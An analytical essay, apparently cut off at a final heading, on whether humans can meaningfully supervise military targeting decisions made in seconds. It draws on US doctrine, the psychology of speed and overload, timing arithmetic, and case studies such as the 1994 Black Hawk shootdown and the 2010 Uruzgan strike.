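# Whether people can supervise military decisions made in seconds and under information overload

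## What does it mean to supervise a military decision?

Supervising a military decision means checking a choice that a machine or another person has proposed or is already carrying out, while having the power to stop it. Armed forces do this routinely. A watch officer on a warship supervises the combat system and the sailors at its consoles, and a lawyer in a targeting cell reviews proposed strikes. The practice has become contentious because computers now propose many of these choices, often faster than people can check them.

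In an invented case, an operator sits at an air-defence console on a ship. A radar track appears 40 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second, a plausible speed for either a cruise missile or an airliner. It doesn't respond to IFF (identification friend or foe), the radio equipment that queries an aircraft's identity. The combat system labels the track hostile, recommends firing an interceptor, and starts a 90-second countdown. Other tracks crowd the screen, and two people are talking in her headset.

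Suppose the ship's interceptors can't stop anything closer than 10 kilometres. The track then has 30 kilometres to cover, which takes 120 seconds, and the system takes the first 30 of those to identify it. That leaves the operator 90 seconds, which she can't extend. If she presses the button in that time, she may have judged the matter herself or only agreed to it.

### The kill chain and the value of speed

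Her decision is one link in what militaries call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The usual American list has six steps: find, fix (pin down the location), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage, and assess. The operator enters at the fourth step, after software has done most of the first three and shaped nearly everything she sees.

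The case for moving through the chain quickly draws heavily on John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a contest between two cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using training and expectations to make sense of what one has observed. If one side completes its cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, and its responses get worse each time. Speed also matters because missile launchers drive away and enemy guns keep firing until someone hits them. But a crew that has oriented wrongly gains nothing from deciding quickly, because it only makes its mistake sooner.

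American doctrine leans towards speed. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg reporters read the new text. According to their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine states that AI is expected to shorten the time from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations". It also describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while acknowledging that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, though how reassuring that is depends on what "in the loop" means.

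### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself unless a person stops it in time. A human is *out of the loop* when the system selects and attacks targets with no human input at all. The first two differ in what happens if the operator freezes. If a warship's air-defense operator is in the loop, no interceptor launches, and a real missile gets through. If she is on the loop, the system launches an interceptor anyway and may shoot down an airliner.

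In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should give up this vocabulary. He first objects that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" aircraft. A pilot tells uncrewed aircraft what to do and they carry it out, so one analyst can put the pilot in the loop and another on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

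DiNapoli's more serious objection is that the terms set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. An officer who clicks "approve" every few seconds counts as in the loop, just like one who studies the evidence for twenty minutes. He also objects that talk of the loop hides the people who made earlier decisions, which can lead us to underestimate human control. Whoever decided when the ship's system may label a track hostile exercised some control long before the track appeared. These are good objections to using the loop as a standard of control, but the terms are still useful for describing what the system does when nobody acts.

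That default has been shifting for some years. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, told senators that the United States had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli).

A separate distinction is whether the machine itself attacks. A *decision support system* is software that sorts information or recommends targets or actions but does not fire. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software that ranks buildings for bombing is decision support, however many people die as a result. A ship's gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, even though most people find it less troubling.

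Ramos (2026) led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he draws the moral line at letting a machine make the decision instead of informing it. He would have welcomed software that fused his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. A recommendation with a countdown complicates this distinction because it partly informs the decision and partly makes it.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the official definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software running the kill chain as well as the drone. This software fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, and the paper argues that it will soon select and engage them without a human in the loop. The argument has some force even while a person still approves every strike. If that person accepts each recommendation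 within seconds, a system labeled "decision support" does nearly the same work as an autonomous weapon.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Governments mainly use two phrases to describe what they want from the human. *Meaningful human control* means that a person has enough time, information and authority to make a real judgement about the use of force. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. British policy documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

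*DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a version from November 2012, and aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, confirmed this to reporters and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

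The two phrases set different requirements. Judgement can come early, as when a captain decides to switch a defensive system to automatic in a particular stretch of sea, whereas control suggests that somebody can still intervene once the shooting starts. The American sentence also covers design, since it requires that the weapon *allow* judgement. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept this wording from 2012 and missed the chance to clear up its ambiguity. "Meaningful" is vague too, but it at least rules out an approval that nobody had the means to withhold.

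If the invented operator's console has an abort button and her captain thought carefully about when to activate the system, the ship probably satisfies the American wording, but whether she has meaningful control depends on what she can do in 90 seconds. DiNapoli thinks the two standards are closer than the diplomacy suggests, because he believes the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in a "disjointed form" and should simply adopt it for targeting. He may be right about American practice, but the American text still sets no minimum standard.

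The directive applies to weapon systems and, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy in a policy database, excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside the directive, at least on a plain reading.

The president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in 2026, but no public report of a new version has appeared. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense's newer title) until 3 September, 90 days, to issue the update and required a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and urged the Pentagon to use it to separate terms that people routinely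 conflate, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". After the UN talks in Geneva in early September, Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays Washington Post reporting, still cited the January 2023 text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued something without announcing it. Until that becomes clear, the 2023 version is the one to use.

### Four conditions for real supervision

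Supervising a military decision may require more than being in the loop. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) draw on the literature on meaningful human control to set out what a supervisor must do. The person must understand what the system is doing, monitor it as it works, be able to intervene if it errs, and be accountable for the result. For decisions made in seconds, it helps to restate these requirements as four conditions that an investigator could check afterwards.

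The supervisor needs *time to judge*. How much time depends on the check, so no fixed number of seconds works for every decision. Reading a track's altitude takes a moment, while calling an unknown aircraft by radio and waiting for a reply might take half a minute or more. A sensible minimum is enough time for one check that could change the supervisor's decision.

She also needs *information that does not come only from the machine*. If the operator sees only the hostile symbol that the system drew, her agreement adds nothing to the system's classification. A second source helps only if it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. Ramos's error shows how hard this is to arrange even among people. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The machine-gunners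 were confirming what the snipers had seen, so he had fewer independent checks than it must have seemed at the time.

Supervision also requires *understanding what the machine can get wrong*. An operator should know, for example, that the system sometimes attaches one aircraft's IFF reply to another aircraft's track when the two fly close together, so that she can use her few seconds to check for that error. She doesn't need to know how the software works inside. Without knowing the system's likely errors, she must either doubt everything, which she has no time to do, or fall back on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

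Finally, she needs *authority to refuse without penalty*. A reject button is not enough if approval takes one click while rejection takes a written explanation to an impatient superior, because staff can see that the organisation wants them to approve. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. It is reasonable to hold people to that standard only if they could have refused.

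These conditions should be treated as matters of degree. If they were applied strictly, hardly any commander would ever have supervised anything, since platoon leaders had to act on reports they could not verify long before targeting software existed. But none of the conditions can be dropped, because strength in one does little to make up for the absence of another. For example, an hour of study does little to help a commander check a picture that came entirely from the machine.

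Public attitudes give these conditions some political importance. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People evidently care whether a human takes part, so governments have an incentive to promise human involvement. The researchers did not ask how much time that human should have.

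### Who set the clock?

Tempo is the rate at which decisions arrive and must be made, and it has two different origins. The operator on the ship faces *imposed* tempo, because an incoming object sets her deadline and neither she nor her captain can postpone it. Refusing to fire is also risky. If the track is a missile, a false veto (rejecting a correct recommendation) may kill the crew.

In another invented example, two officers in a targeting cell review strike recommendations over a ten-hour shift. With 200 recommendations, each gets six minutes of one officer's attention. Then the headquarters installs better software and the list grows to 2,000. Each recommendation now gets 36 seconds, less than half of what the ship's operator had. But no missile is heading for the cell, so its commander could halve the list, add reviewers, or carry the remainder over to the next day. This is *chosen*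 tempo. Delay here usually means a later or missed strike, while haste endangers the people at the target.

Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it singles out a class of operator-supervised weapons for defensive jobs, such as protecting crewed bases and ships from attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in great numbers. The case for letting a machine act first is strongest in these situations, and it doesn't automatically extend to a target list of buildings.

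Some cases fall in between. A mobile launcher that will drive off in four minutes puts the attacker under time pressure, but if he waits he normally loses an opportunity, not his ship. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, the enemy is imposing the tempo. The distinction therefore depends on what happens, and to whom, if the decision comes late.

Even against a faster enemy, commanders can choose which decisions to hurry. This answers a more serious challenge, that rivalry turns all chosen tempo into imposed tempo. The revised American targeting doctrine contains a version of that argument, that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An enemy who strikes faster does increase the disadvantage of every minute that a headquarters spends checking, and the total disadvantage over a campaign could be large.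 But commanders can decide where to accept it. They might rush the approval of strikes on radars that are guiding missiles at their own aircraft and still take an hour to review a strike on an apartment block.

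## How do time pressure and overload degrade judgement?

A fast tempo affects the person at the console in much the same ways whether it is imposed or chosen. She acts on less evidence than she would like and loses track of some of what she has already seen. Stress narrows what she looks at, and she tends to fit new data to what she already expects.

### Deciding on less evidence

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people trade accuracy for speed. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the research on choices to a 1911 experiment in which people judged which of two lines was longer, and their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. In the leading explanation, the brain collects evidence until the support for one answer reaches a threshold. Because the evidence is noisy, a lower threshold produces a faster answer but gives the noise less time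 to average out, so the answer is more likely to result from noise alone.

Suppose each clue an operator takes in points to the right answer 60% of the time, and she decides once one answer leads by *k* clues. Her chance of error is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5^*k*), where 1.5 is 0.6 divided by 0.4. Reducing the lead she requires from six clues to two cuts the average number of clues she needs from about 25 to about four, but raises her chance of error from 8% to 31%.

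Settling for less evidence can be sensible, since a missile keeps approaching while an operator thinks. According to Heitz, one threshold of evidence earns the most reward per unit of time, and people in laboratories come close to it, even when the best setting changes between blocks of trials. But those people make the same kind of choice repeatedly, while a ship's crew may face a real unknown track only once and has little chance to learn the consequences of its haste.

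The threshold may not be the whole explanation. Heitz notes that some researchers think haste also changes how strongly the brain responds to incoming evidence. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found that people under time pressure lowered their thresholds but also accumulated evidence faster, which partly made up for the haste. However, *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* found that accuracy was lower under a tighter deadline even when people took equally long to respond. If that holds for operators, a countdown on the screen can harm their judgement even when they answer no faster than they would have without it.

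### Memory, attention and the expected story

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work on at once. An air-defence operator relies on it when she compares a track's height now with its height 20 seconds ago while remembering which aircraft her captain asked about. People can follow up to about five moving objects in a perceptual task, according to research cited in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). A busy screen can show dozens of tracks. When the operator can't keep them all in mind, she has to look again, which takes time, or rely on the labels the system has attached to them.

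Stress makes this worse for some people. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, and some described tunnel vision during emergencies. They also discuss an earlier simulation in which paramedics under high stress still completed their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. The effect depends partly on whether people feel able to meet the demands. Those who do may perform better under stress, while those who feel overwhelmed tend to do worse. If supervisors respond to stress as the paramedics did, they might still press "approve", which is a rehearsed step, but fail to notice that two reports contradict each other, which takes memory and conversation.

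*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) measured the narrowing of attention by tracking the eyes of 32 people as they watched animated clips from a driver's seat. Some clips showed a stationary car blocking the lane ahead. At the end of one-second clips, 10% of viewers were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48% when there was none. With three seconds or more, viewers reconstructed hazardous scenes about as accurately as harmless ones, so a little extra time largely made up for the narrowing.

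Extra time improved their decisions less. When a hazard was present, viewers chose the right manoeuvre 75 to 80% of the time in clips of three to nine seconds, and longer clips brought little improvement. The researchers suspect this was because the cars blocking an escape lane became apparent only near the end of the clips. Extra time likewise helps an operator little if the information that would change her mind hasn't arrived.

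An operator interprets what she sees in light of what she already expects. If her briefing warned of an attack, an aircraft's radio silence seems hostile, although an airline pilot busy with air traffic control would be silent too. The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* made this kind of error in 1988, when they mistook an airliner's climb for a descent and shot it down.

The clue-counting example shows why expectation and haste are worse together. Suppose the track is an airliner, but the briefing gives "hostile" a head start of one clue. An operator who waits for a lead of six is then wrong about 12% of the time instead of 8%, while one who settles for a lead of two is wrong 58% of the time instead of 31%. These figures understate the problem, because they assume that the operator reads each new clue neutrally. A good briefing is still useful, because it is right more often than it is wrong,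 and when it is right, the head start saves time. But a crew in a hurry is less likely to notice when the briefing is wrong.

### How experts can be fast and right

Some people still decide well in seconds. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents they had handled. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. Commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type.

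Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the study, and his colleagues called this *recognition-primed decision*. Klein later described the steps in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a paper he wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for studying the errors of intuition. The commander recognises a pattern, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in the current situation. If he thinks it will work, he acts. If he sees a flaw, he tries to adjust the action, and he turns to the next most plausible one only if he can't easily fix the first. He saves time because he considers one option at a time and stops at the first that will do.

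The evidence for this comes from commanders' recollections, which may be tidier than their thinking was at the fire. As a precaution, the interviewers first pressed each commander for signs of deliberate calculation and looked for another explanation only when they found none, so their questions were biased against the result they got. Even so, interviews about how experts decide can't establish how often recognition leads them to the wrong decision.

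Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had an adequate chance to learn its regularities. Confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is right. When Kahneman assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, he was convinced he could tell who would do well. He remained convinced even after results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

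An air-defence operator meets these conditions only in part. Missiles and airliners obey physics, so their speeds and heights follow patterns that she can learn. But an enemy may try to look harmless, and few operators ever see a real attack, so most of what they recognise comes from exercises. If the planners of those exercises make nearly every unknown track hostile, she will learn to recognise attacks faster than airliners. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) told a workshop that the model can also help explain bad decisions. The model's steps show one weakness. When an operator imagines how an interceptor launch will go, she tests whether the launch would work, but she may never test her belief that the track is hostile.

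### How many seconds does a missile leave?

Even an expert needs some time, and against a low-flying missile the amount depends first on geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which it comes into view is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The constant treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, to allow for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere.

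With a radar 16 metres above the sea and a missile at 4 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or 24.7 kilometres. A missile at 270 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 91 seconds. One at 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound, takes about 36 seconds. The operator in the earlier example could see her track at 40 kilometres only because it was flying higher.

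The crew can't spend all of that time on judgement. Assume, for illustration, that the radar takes 5 seconds to detect the missile and the combat system takes another 10 to establish a track and label it. The interceptor leaves the ship 4 seconds after the order and then averages 600 metres per second. It must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and it covers that distance in 8.3 seconds.

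| | Missile at 270 m/s | Missile at 680 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to the 5 km line | 73.0 s | 29.0 s |
| Minus interceptor launch and flight | 12.3 s | 12.3 s |
| Minus detection and tracking | 15.0 s | 15.0 s |
| Left for judgement | 45.7 s | 1.7 s |

The operator has time for a real check, such as a radio call, when the slower missile is approaching. But if the captain wants time to see whether the first interceptor hit and to fire a second if it missed, the first must leave earlier. Allowing 5 seconds to assess the result cuts the time to decide from 46 seconds to about 21. With the faster missile, there is no time for a second attempt and hardly any to decide about the first.

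These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and varying them shows where a navy could find more time. Halving the time for detection and tracking would give the crew facing the faster missile about 9 seconds. Raising the radar would gain far more time than that, and far more than any amount of operator training could. Radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 234 kilometres away, which is over 14 minutes of flight at the slower speed and almost 6 minutes at the faster.

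### How a backlog shortens scrutiny

A queue can put a reviewer in a targeting cell under similar pressure. Suppose one officer reviews strike recommendations that arrive at random. Her reviews average five minutes, so she can finish 12 an hour. Many are short and a few are long, which the standard model represents with an exponential distribution. The average wait before she starts a case, in hours, is the fraction of her time that she is busy divided by her spare capacity, which is 12 minus the number of cases that arrive per hour.

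If a person can handle 12 cases an hour and 10 arrive, the average wait is (10/12) ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or 25 minutes. One more case an hour raises it to 55 minutes, with about ten cases waiting on average. At 12 an hour, the backlog grows without limit. The wait rises this steeply because cases arrive unevenly. Three may come at once after several minutes with none, and the person can't use those idle minutes to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

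The reviewing officer can clear her backlog by hurrying. If her reviews average two minutes instead of five, the mean wait at 11 cases an hour drops from 55 minutes to about one. Her superiors will notice the shorter wait at once, but they may not discover a mistake that the other three minutes would have caught until months later, if ever. Adding a second officer to the same queue would reduce the mean wait nearly as much, to about 80 seconds, with reviews still averaging five minutes.

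The standard model overstates waits if review times vary less than it assumes. If every review took exactly five minutes, waits for a single reviewer would be half as long, though they would still climb steeply near full capacity. The example of a hypothetical targeting cell with 2,000 recommendations a shift understated the time pressure, because 36 seconds per case left no slack. If recommendations arrived at random, officers would have to review them faster than that to keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

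The same arithmetic limits how many drones or ground robots one person can direct. Robotics researchers call this number *fan-out*, and the usual estimate is

1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each vehicle can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can handle five vehicles.

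This estimate is better treated as an upper limit than as the number of vehicles to assign her, because it assumes that they need her one at a time. In combat, several are likely to need her at once because they meet the same enemy at the same moment. If she spends 10 seconds remembering what each vehicle was doing before she can help it, the estimate falls to four. If she halves her interaction time to 15 seconds by looking less carefully, it rises to nine. The formula counts the vehicles an operator can keep busy, but does not measure whether she is still judging what they do.

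### How long does it take to regain awareness?

The most detailed studies of how long people take to grasp a changing situation involve cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This spread matters more than the mean because a warning timed for the average driver leaves too little time for the minority who take much longer. Researchers in the reviewed articles mostly recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' warning. Much longer warnings can backfire, because drivers may take them for false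 alarms.

Drivers can take the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic around them. In a 2017 study, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people traffic clips lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to recreate the final scene of each clip by placing the cars on a map. Accuracy about the number and position of the cars levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, while accuracy about their relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Whether participants felt they had had enough time did not predict how well they did, which is a problem for any procedure that relies on operators to say when they are being rushed.

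Reaction speed is also a poor measure of safety. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In a small experiment in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people drove a simulated car using the controls of a surgical robot. Their collisions showed a partial correlation with their awareness of the situation but none with how quickly they took over.

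The driver studies are a looser parallel to combat than Policy Bytes' *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* suggests. The paper, which proposes a five-second minimum before most lethal engagements, treats them as a close civilian parallel. The people in both of Lu's studies were mostly students or other young adults watching clips in which the cars kept to their lanes. An air-defence operator has trained for her task and is usually watching the screen before the alarm, so she may grasp the layout faster than they did. But she must also identify each track, which may be disguised as something else, and drivers don't face that problem. The driver studies don't estimate how long identification takes, and it probably takes longer than grasping the layout.

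The drivers' figures are most useful as a rough lower bound on the time needed by someone who has not been watching the screen, such as an officer called over to approve a shot. By those figures, the 46 seconds left by the slower missile would let such an officer take in the positions and most of the relative speeds, with perhaps 20 seconds left for one check. The faster missile leaves 1.7 seconds, less than the average driver needs to make a first deliberate move.

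## What do pilots and soldiers report about their own mistakes?

In the best-documented mistakes by aircrews, the crews seldom had to decide as quickly as they would against a supersonic missile. Inquiries have closely examined four mistaken attacks, two over Iraq and two over Afghanistan. The people who fired had between a few minutes and more than three hours to decide, and most of them could have waited longer at little risk to themselves. Cockpit recordings are the best evidence of what they were thinking, because people who may face charges have reasons to remember selectively.

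### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s were sweeping the no-fly zone over northern Iraq before other coalition aircraft entered it. At 10:22 the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, reported a slow, low-flying radar contact 64 kilometres away. The contact was two US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying coalition officers and Kurdish civilians. At 10:30 Wickson fired a missile at the rear helicopter, and his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, then shot down the other. All 26 people on board the helicopters died.

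The pilots used some of those eight minutes to query the helicopters by IFF in two modes. The first query failed because the Black Hawks were transmitting the wrong code for the zone. Army helicopters had been doing this for almost two years, and several radar crews had noticed but none had told the helicopter crews. The second query got a friendly reply for a moment, but the reply then stopped for reasons that investigators never established.

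Wickson then flew past to identify the helicopters. He was doing about 450 knots and they were doing about 130, so if he was overtaking them, he covered the last kilometre in roughly six seconds. He passed some 300 metres to one side and took them for Hinds, the Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. A Hind carries weapons on stubby wings, and these Black Hawks had external fuel tanks on similar mounts. The tanks bore large American flags. Nobody had told the pilots that Black Hawks in the zone often flew with such tanks, or that Iraqi Hinds were tan, not dark green. Wickson said later that he had felt no doubt and that a Black Hawk "did not even cross my mind".

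May made his own pass, which could have served as an independent check. He radioed "Tally 2", and he told the accident board he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Wickson could easily have taken the call as agreement, and May didn't correct him. At a later hearing, when he was facing charges, May testified that he had positively identified the helicopters as Hinds. The two accounts conflict, but in both he fired without voicing any doubt.

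The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling the fighters, had labelled the helicopters as friendly on their screens earlier in the morning. That information would have stopped the attack. At 10:12 the helicopters flew into mountainous terrain and disappeared from the radar. An officer sent an electronic arrow to point this out to a superior, who took no action, and the arrow vanished after a minute. The crew believed that the helicopters had landed and removed the friendly labels at 10:21, one minute before Wickson reported his contact.

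By 10:25, friendly IFF returns were reappearing on the AWACS screens in the same place as the contact the F-15s were chasing, but nobody told the pilots. The controller was on his first mission in the zone, and his instructor had gone to the back of the aircraft for a nap. When Wickson reported Hind helicopters, the controller asked his superior whether he was listening, and the superior said only that he was.

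The AWACS crew had time and a source of information that the pilots lacked. The senior combat officer on board also had the authority, at least on paper, to call off the attack. A 1997 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force's investigation had been wrong to say otherwise. But when investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, the officer directing the controllers answered, "No one is responsible." Supervisors can have the time, information and authority to stop a mistake and still fail to stop it if they don't think it is their job.

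The pilots could also have taken longer. The rules required them to try to establish the helicopters' nationality, and the helicopters, flying at 240 kilometres an hour, could not have outrun them. Major General James Andrus, a pilot who led the accident board, told Congress that he would have made another pass. That might have taken a minute or two, in which the helicopters would have moved four to eight kilometres.

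### Attacks on allies at Tarnak Farm and near Basra

On the night of 17 April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt and his flight lead, Major William Umbach, were flying two F-16s home from a patrol over Afghanistan when they saw flashes on the ground near Kandahar. Canadian infantry were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp that coalition troops used as a firing range. Nobody had told the pilots about the exercise, and they took the flashes for fire aimed at them.

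Schmidt asked the AWACS controller for permission to use his cannon. Umbach warned him to make sure the troops weren't friendly. The controller told them to stand by and then to hold fire. Within seconds Schmidt said he was attacking in self-defence, and about half a minute later he released a 500-pound laser-guided bomb. It killed four Canadians and wounded eight. Less than a minute after the release, the controller ordered the pilots to disengage because there were friendly troops at Kandahar.

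The information Schmidt lacked was therefore on its way, and he had several reasons to wait for it: his leader's warning, the order to hold fire, and the nearness of a large coalition base. A joint American and Canadian investigation blamed him chiefly for a failure of flight discipline and Umbach for a failure of leadership, and it also criticised their commanders. In a 2004 reprimand, an Air Force general said Schmidt should have marked the location with his targeting pod, moved to a safe distance and waited for instructions.

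Schmidt maintained that he had believed they were under attack and had acted to protect his leader. His defenders pointed to the missing briefing and to the amphetamines the Air Force gave pilots to stay awake on long flights. His belief may well have been sincere. But he was in a fast aircraft thousands of metres up, and the guns he feared were on the ground, so he could have escaped both the danger and the need to decide quickly by leaving.

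Two American A-10 pilots had a clearer warning on 28 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. They were looking for Iraqi artillery and rocket launchers around Basra when they noticed a line of vehicles. The vehicles belonged to a British reconnaissance patrol and carried orange panels, which coalition forces used to identify themselves to their own aircraft. In the cockpit recording, which a British newspaper published in 2007, the pilots mention the panels almost at once.

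They asked a controller on the ground whether any friendly forces were that far north, and he told them they were well clear. He was dealing with a different target and couldn't see the same vehicles. His answer conflicted with the orange shapes the pilots could see, so they decided the shapes were rockets. About five minutes after first mentioning the panels, one of the pilots attacked with his cannon, then attacked again. He killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull and wounded several other soldiers. Soon afterwards, a controller warned the pilots that there was friendly armour in the area.

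The pilots could probably have avoided the mistake by asking whether any friendly vehicles near this position carried orange panels. They had some reason to hurry, since one of them remarked that they needed to think about getting home. But the vehicles weren't firing at them. Getting home is much less urgent than responding to a missile, and a crew that is running out of time can leave without firing.

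Both crews noticed the evidence. Schmidt heard the order to hold fire, and the A-10 pilots described the panels aloud. Putting the same facts on another display might not have helped, because both crews could fit those facts into an explanation they already had.

### Hours of video over Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada began watching three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. An American special forces team was operating some kilometres from the vehicles, and its commander expected an attack because of intercepted radio messages. After more than three hours of surveillance, he approved a helicopter strike that killed as many as 23 civilians.

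While flying the aircraft and working its camera, the drone crew also had to talk by radio and follow typed messages, some of them from video analysts in Florida whose job was to describe what the camera showed. When the analysts reported possible children, the crew disputed it, and one member complained that the analysts were quicker to identify children than rifles. The children were later described as adolescents, and a description of the group as military-age men shaped the commander's decision. At one point the travellers stopped to pray, which the crew took as further evidence that they were Taliban.

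American officers later told the *New York Times* that information overload was a main cause of the mistake. The crew had been monitoring the video feed while handling dozens of typed and spoken exchanges, and the officers thought the crew had lost track of the reports of children. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, was harsher, finding that the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting had deprived the ground commander of vital information. He also criticised the command posts that should have been checking the information.

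The crew held on to possible weapons and played down possible children. Overload alone should have made them lose alarming and reassuring details at about the same rate, so expectation must have contributed to the errors. Overload probably strengthened the effect of expectation, because people who can't pass on everything tend to keep what fits what they already expect.

The commander on the ground relied on the crew's summary, which left out much of the doubt, rather than working through all those channels himself. More than three hours of watching helped him little, because the extra time gave him more reports from the same source. When the helicopters struck, the vehicles had turned away from his team and were about 12 kilometres from it. That alone should have made him ask whether he needed to strike yet.

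### When every report agrees

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, describes a mistake that a check of his own reports would probably not have caught. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. The Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken casualties. Smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge, and his squad leaders sounded uneasy.

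A Ranger commander authorised fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy. He then learned from a panicked radio call that his men had fired on other Rangers. A bullet had wounded one, and a ricochet had nearly blinded another. The fight continued for about seven more hours.

Such agreement can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each of three sources misleads a commander one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three mislead him together only once in a thousand cases. If the machine-gunners always see what the snipers have just described, the figure rises to one in a hundred. If the intercepts are also accurate about an enemy nearby but don't show who is in the scopes, it rises to one in ten, the same as with the snipers alone.

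Ramos had better grounds for haste than the pilots did. By his account, the enemy really was close, and waiting could have got his men killed. He needed a different kind of report, such as the current position of every other Ranger on the ridge. His story is one man's recollection after 17 years, in an essay meant to make a case about autonomous weapons, but he is critical of his own judgement in it.

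### The F-15Es shot down over Kuwait

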